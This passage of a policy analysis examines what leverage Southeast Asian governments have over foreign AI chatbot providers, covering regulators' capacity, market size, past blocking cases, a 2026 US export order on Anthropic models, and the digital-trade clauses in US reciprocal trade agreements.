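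Their powers apply only where personal data is involved, however, and many AI risks have little to do with it. The chatbot that gives bad dengue advice may handle its users' data properly, and a model's ability to write hacking tools does not breach a privacy law. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness in incident reporting. Duties borrowed from another field cover only the events that field was concerned with, so a serious AI failure may trigger none of them.

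Capacity also varies between countries. Fulcrum judges Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand better placed than their neighbours to use this model, but adds that their authorities would need new skills to follow an AI system through its whole supply chain. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law called for a dedicated agency, but the government had not set one up when the law took full effect in October 2024. In Vietnam, the police enforce data protection. If they also supervised chatbots, their ministry, which orders platforms to remove criticism of the government, would gain more access to private conversations.

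Data protection authorities are therefore best suited to part of the work. They can investigate how companies handle chatbot conversations, require them to report leaks and press foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Judging a model's medical answers or hacking ability requires a health ministry or a testing institute.

### Whether staff or access is the tighter limit

For most of the region, the shortage of technical staff is a more immediate constraint than access to models. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could have tested Grok's new safeguards with phones and volunteers, but they published no such test. For less than the price of a laptop, any health ministry could buy enough API access to check a chatbot's advice on fever. Both kinds of test could be done under the developers' ordinary terms. If Anthropic offered Cambodia five days of access to an unreleased model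 tomorrow, the government would probably not have a team ready to use it.

Governments struggle to hire people who can test frontier models because the companies that build the models pay far more. They can partly work around this. A team checking medical advice in Javanese needs doctors and Javanese speakers more than machine-learning researchers, and universities can lend specialists for particular tests. Singapore and Malaysia could also train testers from neighbouring countries on open-weight models, which anyone can examine with the safeguards removed.

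Singapore is limited more by access to models than by technical staff. It has an AI safety institute, has published its methods and has taken part in joint tests, but it cannot examine a closed model's hidden abilities before release unless the developer agrees. Hiring another 50 researchers would not change this, though it might make Singapore a more attractive partner.

Singapore can use British test results to fill some of the gaps in its own testing. A 2024 agreement provides for the two countries' safety institutes to share knowledge, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. A model's ability to help with hacking in English is much the same in both countries, so Singapore gains little by repeating a British test. British testers are unlikely to try the same requests in Malay or Tamil, so Singapore's institute could test those languages while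 the UK's tests English, provided that developers let the UK share confidential results. If a developer refused, Singapore would have to rely on whatever the UK published.

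## Market size, dependence and the threat of withdrawal

A provider may obey an order it could contest if it would lose more by refusing than by complying. Southeast Asia has many users of frontier AI, but they bring providers little revenue, and a shutdown would often hurt the country that ordered it more than it would hurt the provider.

### Many users and little revenue

ChatGPT's mobile app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026 after growing 62 per cent in a year, according to Daily Tribune (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, though fast growth is easier from a small base. In October 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT Go, a subscription at about US$5 a month, to nine Southeast Asian countries. Indonesia already had it, and ChatGPT's weekly users in the region had quadrupled, according to Dataconomy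 (2025).

OpenAI's standard plan costs US$20 a month, so a subscriber in Vientiane or Manila is worth much less to the company than one in Chicago. Most users pay nothing. *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users* (Malik, 2026) reports 50 million paying subscribers among 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. The others use OpenAI's computing power every time they ask a question. Losing a million free users might save the company money this year, though it would also lose possible future customers to a rival.

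Anthropic took in US$16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Most of its revenue comes from businesses. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that subscriptions made up less than 20 per cent of 2025 revenue, and that about 47 per cent of sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, which resell Anthropic's models. It also reports that about a third of revenue came from outside the United States. Southeast Asia accounts for only part of that third, which also includes Europe, Japan, India and the rest of the world. Blocking Anthropic's website in a country would not affect most of its sales there, because businesses buy through the API or a cloud company.

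Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. In September 2025 Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, and Indonesia's was 0.36 times. Indonesia has more than forty times as many people of working age, so its total use was still three to four times Singapore's. Koh reports that Singapore's ratio had risen to nearly six by 2026. In Vietnam, software work made up 42.1 per cent of the tasks that Anthropic classified in November 2025, a share second only to India's. Many Vietnamese firms write software for foreign clients, so a block on Claude would hit one of the country's export industries.

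### Offices, data centres and Singapore's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic had set up in four other Asia-Pacific countries before it opened an office in Singapore, according to Koh. Anthropic's customers there include the government's technology agency, the bank DBS, the ride-hailing company Grab and Sea, whose shopping site Shopee runs its customer service chatbots on Claude. The office gives Singapore's officials someone to summon. But Anthropic could close a small sales office without interrupting service to any customer, whereas moving their regional headquarters would be expensive for Google and Meta.

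Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, when it joined a US$13 billion funding round, and it led a larger round in February 2026. As a minority shareholder, GIC can question managers but cannot order them to change a model. If Singapore blocked Claude, it would damage its own investment. Threatening to sell the shares would also put little pressure on the company, which could be worth up to US$2 trillion when it lists on the stock market.

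Data centres are harder to move. Singapore had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2024. Developers who couldn't find enough land and power there have built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and in the Nongsa district of Batam, a nearby Indonesian island. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, expects the region's capacity to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, according to TechNode Global. The US licence rule for chips announced in November 2026 may slow this growth.

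A government that hosts a data centre controls its permits, water and electricity, but the centre usually belongs to a landlord or a cloud company rather than to the developer whose model officials want to change. Anthropic, for example, rents its computing power and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least US$269 billion for it, Rijo reports. If Malaysia cut the power to a cloud company's centre in Johor because of something Claude did, the cloud company and the Malaysian firms that keep their records there would bear the loss. Other investors would notice too. Threatening to cut the power makes more sense when the dispute is over something the cloud company controls, such as which models it sells to Malaysian customers.

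### What the European Union has that Southeast Asia lacks

In 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Act's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about one resident in ten. ChatGPT's search function alone averaged about 159 million, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. It must assess risks every year, submit to independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission has already imposed about €870 million in fines, including €550 million on the shopping site AliExpress.

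A Southeast Asian law that used the same one-in-ten rule would almost certainly cover ChatGPT in the Philippines, where about two in five internet users use it in a given month. Enforcing the law would be harder than writing the threshold. The EU has leverage over OpenAI because Europeans can afford full-price subscriptions, their companies buy a lot of software, and OpenAI has subsidiaries and bank accounts there. The Commission also acts for 27 countries, so a company that defies it risks losing all of them.

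Despite the EU's large market, Washington has called EU fines on US technology companies extortion and threatened to retaliate, and companies have held products back. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next Llama models in the EU, at least those that could handle images, because it found the rules unpredictable. Holding back a product is a milder threat than leaving, and a company can do it quietly by launching elsewhere first. Zenobia Chan, a political scientist, warns in a 2026 Straits Times article, *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, that countries that are neither US adversaries nor priority markets may get new models late or with features missing.

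### When a provider has reason to comply

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together. A provider that cares only about money complies when

C < p × (R + S)

C is the cost of compliance, p is the probability that the government imposes a block and keeps it in place, R is the revenue the provider would lose during the block, and S is the expected cost of other countries copying the block.

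OpenAI does not publish its revenue in individual Southeast Asian countries, so the numbers below are illustrative. India, with about five times Indonesia's population, had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026). At the same rate Indonesia would have 20 million, but the estimate used here is 30 million because Indonesia has wider internet access. The assumed share of users who pay is below the worldwide average because incomes are lower. Laos is the example of a small state. The countries that might copy the block are assumed to be worth ten times as much as Indonesia, or US$270 million over six months.

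| | Indonesia | Laos |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 30 million | 500,000 |
| Share who pay US$5 a month | 3% | 1% |
| R: revenue lost in a six-month block | US$27 million | US$150,000 |
| Chance that the other countries copy it | 10% | 1% |
| S: expected cost of copying | US$27 million | US$2.7 million |
| p: chance that the block is enforced | 50% | 50% |
| Highest cost at which the provider complies | US$27 million | about US$1.4 million |

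Suppose that a filter that adds a dengue warning to answers about fever costs US$2 million to build, test and maintain. The provider would build it for Indonesia but not for Laos. If Indonesia instead wanted the provider to delay a new model for months, at a cost of US$100 million, the provider would accept being blocked there. A company earning US$90 million a day, as Anthropic does, would make up Indonesia's US$27 million in about seven hours.

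In the Lao case, almost all of the threat comes from copying. Without it, the provider would spend no more than US$75,000 to stay. A small state can therefore gain most by asking for something a larger state has already won. Once the provider has built a warning for Indonesia, translating it into Lao and testing it might cost US$50,000, which is less than the Lao market alone is worth.

The formula also explains why copying the EU's fines would achieve little. In this example, Indonesia brings in US$54 million a year. At 6 per cent of turnover, the maximum fine for a company with Anthropic's revenue would be about US$2 billion. The company would leave rather than pay, unless it had assets in Indonesia that a court could seize.

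Companies do not follow the formula exactly. It leaves out principle, which mattered to Wikimedia, and the hope of growth, which makes a market worth more than this year's sales. It also leaves out the provider's own government, which may threaten tariffs on the provider's behalf.

### What the state itself loses

A block also costs the country that imposes it, and the provider knows this. If each of the 30 million Indonesian users lost help worth just US$1 a month, a six-month block would cost them US$180 million, almost seven times what the provider would lose. Under the same assumption, users in Laos would lose US$3 million, twenty times the provider's loss.

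These losses reduce p, the chance of a lasting block. If a provider expected Indonesia to retreat as quickly as it did over PayPal, it might put p at 10 per cent, and the most it would pay to comply would fall from US$27 million to US$5.4 million.

Rival services make the threat of a block easier to believe. If Indonesians could recover nine-tenths of their losses by switching to Gemini or Qwen, the block would cost them only US$18 million. This helps when a single company misbehaves, as with the Grok bans, but much less when officials want the same change from every chatbot, because blocking them all would leave users with no chatbot to switch to. In that case the ministry would do better to settle with one provider first and then take the agreed terms to the others.

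Firms and public offices are harder to compensate for losing a model than people looking for homework help. A company whose software calls one model through an API has written instructions for that model and tested its answers. Chan calls this switching risk. A cheap pilot project can turn into a system that an agency cannot afford to move to another supplier. Singapore is the most exposed country in the region because it uses these tools the most, but it also has the most specialists able to carry out a switch.

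### The iPhone 16 and TikTok Shop

Indonesia has twice blocked a large foreign technology company's product and won substantial concessions. The first was Apple's iPhone 16. Indonesia requires smartphones sold there to have a minimum level of local content, which a company can also reach by investing in training and research. Apple had chosen to fund academies for app developers but had invested less than it promised. In October 2024 the industry ministry declared it illegal to sell the phone.

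Apple offered to invest US$10 million and then US$100 million, and the ministry turned down both offers. In February 2025 they settled on a package of more than US$300 million that included a factory in Batam for AirTags, Apple's tracking devices. The phone went on sale on 11 April. The ministry had put Apple's 2023 sales in Indonesia at about Rp30 trillion, or almost US$2 billion. If the new phones would have made up a third of sales over those six months, Apple lost roughly US$300 million in revenue, close to what it agreed to invest. Both this and the growth in Apple's offers fit the formula. Apple may have doubted at first that the ban would last, but p rose with each month that it did.

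Indonesia's ban on the iPhone 16 did little harm to Indonesians because they could still buy older iPhones and other brands. It was also easy to enforce, since shops need a certificate to sell a phone and local networks refuse service to unregistered imported phones. Travellers could bring an iPhone 16 home for their own use, but nobody could lawfully resell it.

The second case was TikTok Shop, which let people buy goods inside the video app. On 26 September 2023 the trade ministry issued Regulation 31, which barred social media companies from handling sales directly. The government said it wanted to protect small traders from very cheap imports. TikTok closed the shop on 4 October, although by the company's count about six million Indonesian sellers had used it. In December TikTok agreed to buy three-quarters of Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace, and to commit US$1.5 billion to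 the business. The shop reopened under this arrangement on 12 December.

The government could again wait, because shoppers had Tokopedia and Shopee, and many market traders were glad to see TikTok Shop go. Checking compliance was harder than closing TikTok Shop. In early 2024 the minister for cooperatives, Teten Masduki, complained that people could still buy goods without leaving the TikTok app.

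These two victories are weaker evidence of leverage over chatbot providers than their size suggests. A phone has to pass through customs and a shop. An online marketplace needs sellers, couriers and payment companies, nearly all of them in Indonesia and within reach of its officials. A chatbot needs only an internet connection, and many of its users pay nothing. Officials could ask banks and local payment firms to block subscription payments, and OpenAI's decision to accept local currency in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines makes this more practical, but it would not affect free users.

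Apple and TikTok could also each meet the government's terms with money and a local partner, without having to redesign a product to satisfy a health official. A ministry can see whether a factory exists, but it would have to keep testing a chatbot to check that it complied.

Indonesia would therefore find it easier to make an AI company open an office, rent local servers or train Indonesian programmers than to make it change how a model behaves. An office and rented servers have some value for enforcement, since the government can threaten them later. But ministers may be tempted to drop a safety demand in exchange for an investment they can announce.

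### The US order of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how much faster a developer's home state can act. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June. The next day someone published on X a jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

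Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The models also run on a cloud service that many customers share, which made it impractical to cut off only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Stanciuc writes that, by several accounts, the US order was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

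Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it within hours. In the formula, p was close to 1 and the potential loss was the whole company. No Southeast Asian government can make a comparable threat.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected US organisations |
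| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 to users around the world |

The United States restored access in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions received Mythos 5 under that clearance, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). In a letter of 30 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days.

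The models returned with stronger safety systems and a new classifier, a program that checks requests and blocks attempts to use the jailbreak, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not mention the interests of other countries whose citizens use the model. Washington also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

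Firms in Southeast Asia lost access to Fable 5 without warning and had no part in the talks that restored it. The damage was probably small, because the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would do far more harm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that such controls can reach models built into a company's internal tools and automated agents, which some employees may be using without knowing whose model they run on.

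The episode weakens a regulator in Jakarta or Hanoi for reasons that have little to do with market size. A provider that has to satisfy Washington first may have less room to satisfy other governments, and a government that fears suddenly losing access has a reason to stay on good terms with both the company and the United States. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists government actions and attitudes among the risks to its revenue.

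The 18 days are also somewhat encouraging for other governments, because Anthropic dealt with the problem in that time, largely by adding a classifier. If a provider tells a health ministry it would need a year to stop one kind of dangerous answer, the ministry has some reason to be sceptical, although blocking a known jailbreak is easier than correcting medical advice in several languages.

### Whether a provider can comply in one country only

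The cost of compliance depends on whether a provider can change its product for one country alone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford made this question prominent when she described the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU standards worldwide. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* sets out two of her conditions for the effect. Companies must be unable to move their business away from the regulated market (inelasticity), and they must find it hard or expensive to supply that market separately from others (non-divisibility).

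The EU's privacy law met the second condition fairly well, because companies that had rebuilt their systems for collecting and storing personal data saved nothing by running weaker ones for people outside the EU. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI developers can sell one model everywhere and vary only the paperwork.

Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk might force developers to alter the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) goes further, arguing that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures all apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

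Each argument holds for a different kind of rule. X restricted some of Grok's images only in places where they were illegal, which shows that filters can vary by country. But a developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen has no good reason to train a second version that agrees, so the same refusals apply everywhere. People in Vientiane therefore already benefit from some safety work that European, British or American officials asked for, without the Lao government having to threaten anybody.

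But this benefit is uneven. The safety institutes' joint tests suggest that refusals that developers train and test mainly in English may be weaker in Lao or Javanese. And no foreign regulator will ask for a warning about dengue and ibuprofen, because the problem hardly arises in Brussels or London. A government in the region has to make that request itself. Divisibility helps it, because a provider can filter answers to users in Indonesia for perhaps a few million dollars without changing its product anywhere else. If every change had to be worldwide, C would be far higher and providers would nearly always refuse.

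Divisibility also reduces the fear of copying, because a provider that can satisfy Jakarta with a local filter doesn't have to worry much that other countries will want the same one. The provider may worry more about maintaining dozens of slightly different filters, which gives it a reason to prefer that several governments make the same request.

Providers can apply rules by location more easily than by nationality. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, but a provider can usually tell which country a connection comes from. People can use a VPN to get around a local filter, just as they can to get around a block, but few would bother to do so to avoid a medical warning.

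### Chinese, open-weight and regional models

Substitutes help a government bargain. If a US provider threatens to leave, officials can point to Qwen or DeepSeek, and the provider then risks permanently losing the market to a Chinese competitor. Chan notes that US chip restrictions have pushed Chinese firms to lower their prices, make their models run on less advanced hardware and release weights that others can adapt. She expects most governments in the region to mix suppliers rather than depend on one country. In the formula, good substitutes raise p by reducing what the state loses if a provider withdraws.

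A government that switches to a substitute still has to regulate a foreign service. Indonesia or Vietnam would need the same authority, tests and threats to change Alibaba's chatbot as to change a US one. Malaysia has somewhat more influence over Alibaba, which has data centres in Johor, than over a company with nothing in the country. Chan also mentions concerns about censorship, data handling and political influence on Chinese platforms. A ministry that replaced a US chatbot with a Chinese one might fix its dengue problem but introduce another, such as slanted answers about the South China Sea.

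Open-weight models make public services less vulnerable to withdrawal, but they also make criminal use harder to police. Once a Thai hospital has a copy on its own servers, neither the US government nor the developer can switch it off, and Thai officials can inspect the copy and order the hospital to change it. They cannot do this to a fraud gang that runs the same model in secret.

The difference shows in who would run the substitute:

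| Substitute | If a US provider leaves | Who could officials order to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chatbot | Users can switch the same day | A foreign company, as before |
| Open-weight model run by a local firm | The firm needs servers and engineers | The local firm |
| Open-weight model run privately | Skilled users can continue | Usually nobody they can find |
| SEA-LION run by a public body | Routine services can continue | The public body |

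Singapore's SEA-LION is the region's best-known attempt at a substitute. Teo said that people had downloaded it more than 200,000 times, which counts copies rather than users and is far below the billion people who open ChatGPT's app each month. Its developers do not need to match a frontier model. Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a computer scientist, argues in The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), written eleven days after Anthropic switched off its models, that regional models can serve as a reserve. A public service could use a small local or open model for routine questions, a frontier model for complicated ones and human officers for sensitive decisions. If the frontier model disappeared, the service would slow down or lose some features but keep running.

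A spare model costs money even in ordinary times, because an agency must test two models instead of one and keep the spare up to date, but it is still cheaper than building a frontier model. Teo called the idea that a country must own every layer of AI, from chips to applications, "neither realistic nor helpful for most countries". She would rather they stay free to choose suppliers and build up their own researchers and developers.

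SEA-LION depends partly on Alibaba because its makers build it on the company's Qwen model. If Alibaba kept the next version of Qwen closed, the SEA-LION team would have to find another base or fall behind. The older copies would still work, which is enough for a hospital's appointment system but probably not for a bank that needs protection against the newest hacking tools.

A reserve model gives a government the most leverage over services it runs or licenses. If Indonesia's health ministry had a tested local model ready for its hospitals, it could credibly threaten to end a foreign supplier's contract unless the supplier added the dengue warning. A reserve model would help much less with services the public uses directly, because few Indonesians who use ChatGPT for letters, schoolwork and computer code would accept a weaker model, and many would turn to a VPN instead.

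## Trade agreements that limit what regulators may demand

A government with the law and the leverage to act against a US provider may still have promised the United States not to use them in certain ways. Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia have each signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, in which a country accepts limits on its rules and the United States agrees to lower its tariff on that country's exports. Malaysia and Cambodia signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, and Indonesia signed on 19 February 2026. Indonesia was to pay a tariff of 19 per cent instead of the 32 per cent that President Trump had threatened, according to *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), a critical review by the US consumer group Public Citizen.

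### What the three countries promised

All three promise to refrain from measures that "discriminate against U.S. digital services". The *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) does not define "discriminate", which normally means treating a company worse than its local or foreign rivals. A rule that required a safety test of ChatGPT but not of Qwen would clearly break the promise. A footnote adds that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". Public Citizen points out that Indonesia's agreement has no such footnote.

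The three also agree not to make a US company transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, the trade body that asked Vietnam for a moratorium, quotes the exceptions. In each country a regulator or court can still require a company to show source code (the instructions programmers write), or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Indonesia's and Malaysia's clauses also exempt government purchasing. Malaysia's has four further exceptions, for commercial contracts, software in critical infrastructure, code changes required by Malaysian law, and measures to keep banks and payment systems sound.

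| | Malaysia | Indonesia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Promises none, but keeps a "right to regulate" | Promises none | Promises none, and no digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably" restricts US commerce |
| Exceptions to the source-code ban | Six | Specific investigations, government purchasing | Specific investigations |
| Data transfers abroad | Must allow them, with appropriate protections | Same, and must recognise US data protection as adequate | Must allow them freely |
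| Payments | Must stop requiring 6 per cent of local revenue from US platforms and cloud companies | May not make US platforms support news organisations | No clause |

The clause on adequate protection would weaken any future Indonesian data protection agency. The agency could still punish a chatbot provider for a leak, but it could hardly stop the provider from sending users' conversations to the United States on the ground that US law protects them poorly. Public Citizen objects that Indonesia's own law calls for a factual assessment of how well the other country protects data.

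Malaysia had required the platforms and cloud companies to pay into a domestic fund in order to operate. A cloud company with RM1 billion of Malaysian revenue would have owed RM60 million a year, six times the highest fine under the country's Online Safety Act.

### Powers that would go with the concessions

Some less prominent clauses would remove tools that the region's regulators already use. Malaysia must repeal or permanently suspend a directive that sent all DNS traffic to local servers. Its internet providers had begun to apply the directive in 2024, and the government shelved it within days after public complaints. The directive would have made blocks harder to evade, because a customer who switched to a foreign DNS server to get round a block on Grok would have been sent back to a Malaysian one.

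Indonesia promises not to require companies to process data in the country, "particularly in the financial space", provided its authorities have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to data held abroad. The banking regulator, OJK, would probably no longer be able to set conditions before a bank sends loan files to a foreign model. It would gain a strong claim to see the data, but it could not learn from a bank's files how the developer trained the model.

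The agreement also exempts US companies and goods from Indonesia's local content requirements, which the industry ministry used to block sales of the iPhone 16. The ministry could not do the same to a US company's device with a built-in AI assistant.

### Whether the agreements are in force

Each agreement takes effect only after both governments notify each other in writing that they have finished their domestic procedures. Cambodia's takes effect immediately after that, Malaysia's after 60 days and Indonesia's after 90. CCIA's guide, last updated in August 2026, lists these conditions but does not name any agreement that has met them.

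Indonesia was still some way from ratifying the agreement at the end of the year. On 1 December its trade ministry was preparing to implement it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions* (2026). The government hoped to finalise a tariff deal in December or January, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes US reciprocal tariff deal by December or January* (2026), so some terms may still change. Even if the two sides exchanged notices in January, the agreement would not take effect before April 2027 unless they chose an earlier date.

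One day after Indonesia signed its agreement, the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that the agreements were meant to reduce, removing much of the reason for signing. Trump had imposed those tariffs under an emergency-powers law, and he then replaced them with a 10 per cent tariff on imports from around the world, under a law that allows such tariffs for at most 150 days.

When that tariff expired on 24 July, the United States imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies over forced labour (Xinhua, *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM*, 2026). Malaysia got the lowest rate. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) explained that this rate depended on labour reforms Malaysia had promised. In November the US trade representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies also justified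 action, and published a report on each economy (USTR, 2026). By the end of the month Indonesia was seeking talks over a proposed 18 per cent tariff (Antara News, *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff*, 2026). Malaysia planned to negotiate until early 2027 to keep its total tariff at or below the 19 per cent in its agreement (Winarno, *Malaysia teruskan rundingan, pertahan tarif AS tidak lebih 19 peratus*, 2026). Malaysiakini headlined the complaint *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The Malaysian government was thus asking the United States to honour the bargain even though the court had struck down the tariffs behind it.

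The new tariffs are based on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government act against foreign policies, including digital rules, that it finds unreasonable and harmful to US commerce. In 2020 the US trade representative opened a Section 301 investigation into a digital services tax that Indonesia was considering, and closed it the next year because Indonesia had not adopted the tax.

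Even a small US tariff on Indonesian goods involves more money than a chatbot provider has at stake in Indonesia. The United States imported about US$28 billion of goods from Indonesia in 2024, so each percentage point of tariff amounts to about US$280 million a year. That is roughly five times the US$54 million that a provider earns in Indonesia in the previous section's example. US importers pay the duty, but Indonesian factories lose orders or have to cut their prices. A trade minister who has just spent months negotiating over an 18 per cent tariff is unlikely to welcome a health ministry's plan to block ChatGPT.

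### Three rules tested against the clauses

If Malaysia's planned AI law required officials to inspect a frontier model before anyone could sell it in the country, they could probably ask the company for its test results or an account for querying the model, because neither reveals how the company built it. Asking for source code would break the ban on such demands unless an exception applied. Officials might call the check a "specific inspection", but a check that every model must pass looks like a condition for doing business, and exempting it as specific would make the ban meaningless.

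The source code clause matters less than it seems, because a chatbot's answers depend mostly on its weights rather than its code. The agreements are awkward to apply to a request to test a model without its safeguards. Weights are almost certainly "proprietary knowledge", so the ban covers them, but the exception for investigations mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. A developer could therefore argue that investigators may read its code but may not run its model without safeguards, even after an accident. Malaysia has the most options, since its central bank could cite the exception for sound banking and a ministry could make access a condition of purchase.

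Another clause requires all three countries to admit US goods that meet US or international standards without further conformity assessment. It covers a US-made hospital scanner that contains a language model, but not an online chatbot, because a chatbot is not a good. Indonesia's health ministry could not require the scanner to pass an additional Indonesian-language test before import, but it could still require its own hospitals to test the scanner before using it on patients.

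The second rule is the requirement to appoint a local representative, which Vietnam imposes on a few foreign providers. None of the three agreements mentions such a requirement. Indonesia and Cambodia promise only that new rules will not treat US service suppliers worse than local or other foreign ones. A rule that every provider must name someone in the country formally meets this test, although only foreign companies would have to pay a lawyer to fill the role. Indonesia already makes registered operators appoint a resident contact person. But it has also promised to address existing barriers that "undermine reciprocity", a phrase broad enough for the United States to object to almost any rule.

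Malaysia faces a stricter limit, though indirectly. Its agreement gives US companies the benefit of any commitment on services that Malaysia "has made or hereafter makes" to another country outside ASEAN. This wording covers past commitments as well as the future ones that CCIA describes. Malaysia belongs to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact of mainly Pacific countries, which forbids members to require a representative office as a condition for supplying a service across borders. Malaysia therefore could not require OpenAI to open an office unless it has reserved the right to do so. It could probably still ask for a named agent, such as a law firm, to receive letters.

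The third rule is a duty that applies only to the largest providers, such as a yearly outside audit for any chatbot that one resident in ten uses. The wording is neutral, but every company above the threshold might be American. The clauses on digital taxes forbid discrimination "in law or in fact", while the clause on digital services uses only the word "discriminate". A regulator could argue that the drafters deliberately left out "in fact", and US officials could reply that trade law has long treated a rule's effects as evidence of discrimination. The regulator's case is stronger if the threshold also catches Chinese companies. Malaysia's licensing threshold of eight million users, for example, applied to TikTok and WeChat as well as to Google. Cambodia has the least room to impose such a duty because of its promise about digital competition. CCIA, which regards rules aimed at large platforms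 as a trade barrier, found no comparable clause in the Malaysian or Indonesian agreements.

An order to correct bad dengue advice passes all these tests if it specifies the result required. Indonesia could require every chatbot provider to ensure that no more than 1 per cent of its test answers on fever recommend ibuprofen without a warning. It could not require US providers to use a particular filter or a local medical model, because the source-code clause also bans making them "purchase, utilize, or accord a preference to a particular technology".

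### How much AI regulation the agreements prevent

Public Citizen argues that Indonesia will be unable to adopt many rules for the largest technology companies, including AI rules, because those companies will call the rules discriminatory even when they apply to everyone. It adds that regulators are barred from reviewing algorithms and source code as a condition of market access, which makes software and AI less accountable. It also doubts that a "right to regulate" would help, because by its count governments that relied on a similar general exception at the World Trade Organization lost 47 of 49 cases.

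CCIA reads the same agreements as a promise of equal treatment. It stresses that they do not ban digital taxes outright and that regulators can still examine software code in particular cases. CCIA represents companies that would gain from the clauses and hopes these will become a model for later agreements. The Indonesian government emphasises exports, and its trade minister, Budi Santoso, said the agreement would help Indonesian products compete in the US market.

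On the text alone, CCIA's account is more accurate than Public Citizen's. Public Citizen states that the deal prohibits taxes on digital service providers, but the clause bars only discriminatory taxes, so Indonesia can keep collecting value-added tax from OpenAI. Public Citizen describes the source code ban accurately but omits its exception for investigations. Indonesia could require dengue warnings, incident reports and published test results from every provider without breaking any clause that CCIA quotes. CCIA lists no clause in any of the three agreements on content restrictions, the subject of most of Indonesia's blocking powers.

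Public Citizen makes the stronger argument about how a dispute would end. The agreements create no tribunal. A government that believes the other has broken its commitments may "take action" under its own law, after consulting "when practicable". The United States would therefore decide for itself whether an Indonesian audit rule discriminated, and the agreement expressly leaves it free to impose additional tariffs on other grounds. Even before neutral judges, 47 of 49 cases were lost, and Indonesia would have no judges to persuade. Malaysia could cite its footnote in negotiations, but the footnote would give it little other help.

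So far the agreements have not stopped ordinary enforcement against US companies. Malaysia treated X and Google as licensed from January 2026 and blocked Grok that month, less than three months after signing its agreement. Indonesia blocked Wikimedia's login page six days after it signed. But none of these measures did much harm to a large US company, and neither agreement was in force at the time. An order that delayed a new OpenAI model by months would be a much harder test of whether the agreements limit enforcement.

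### Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines and Singapore

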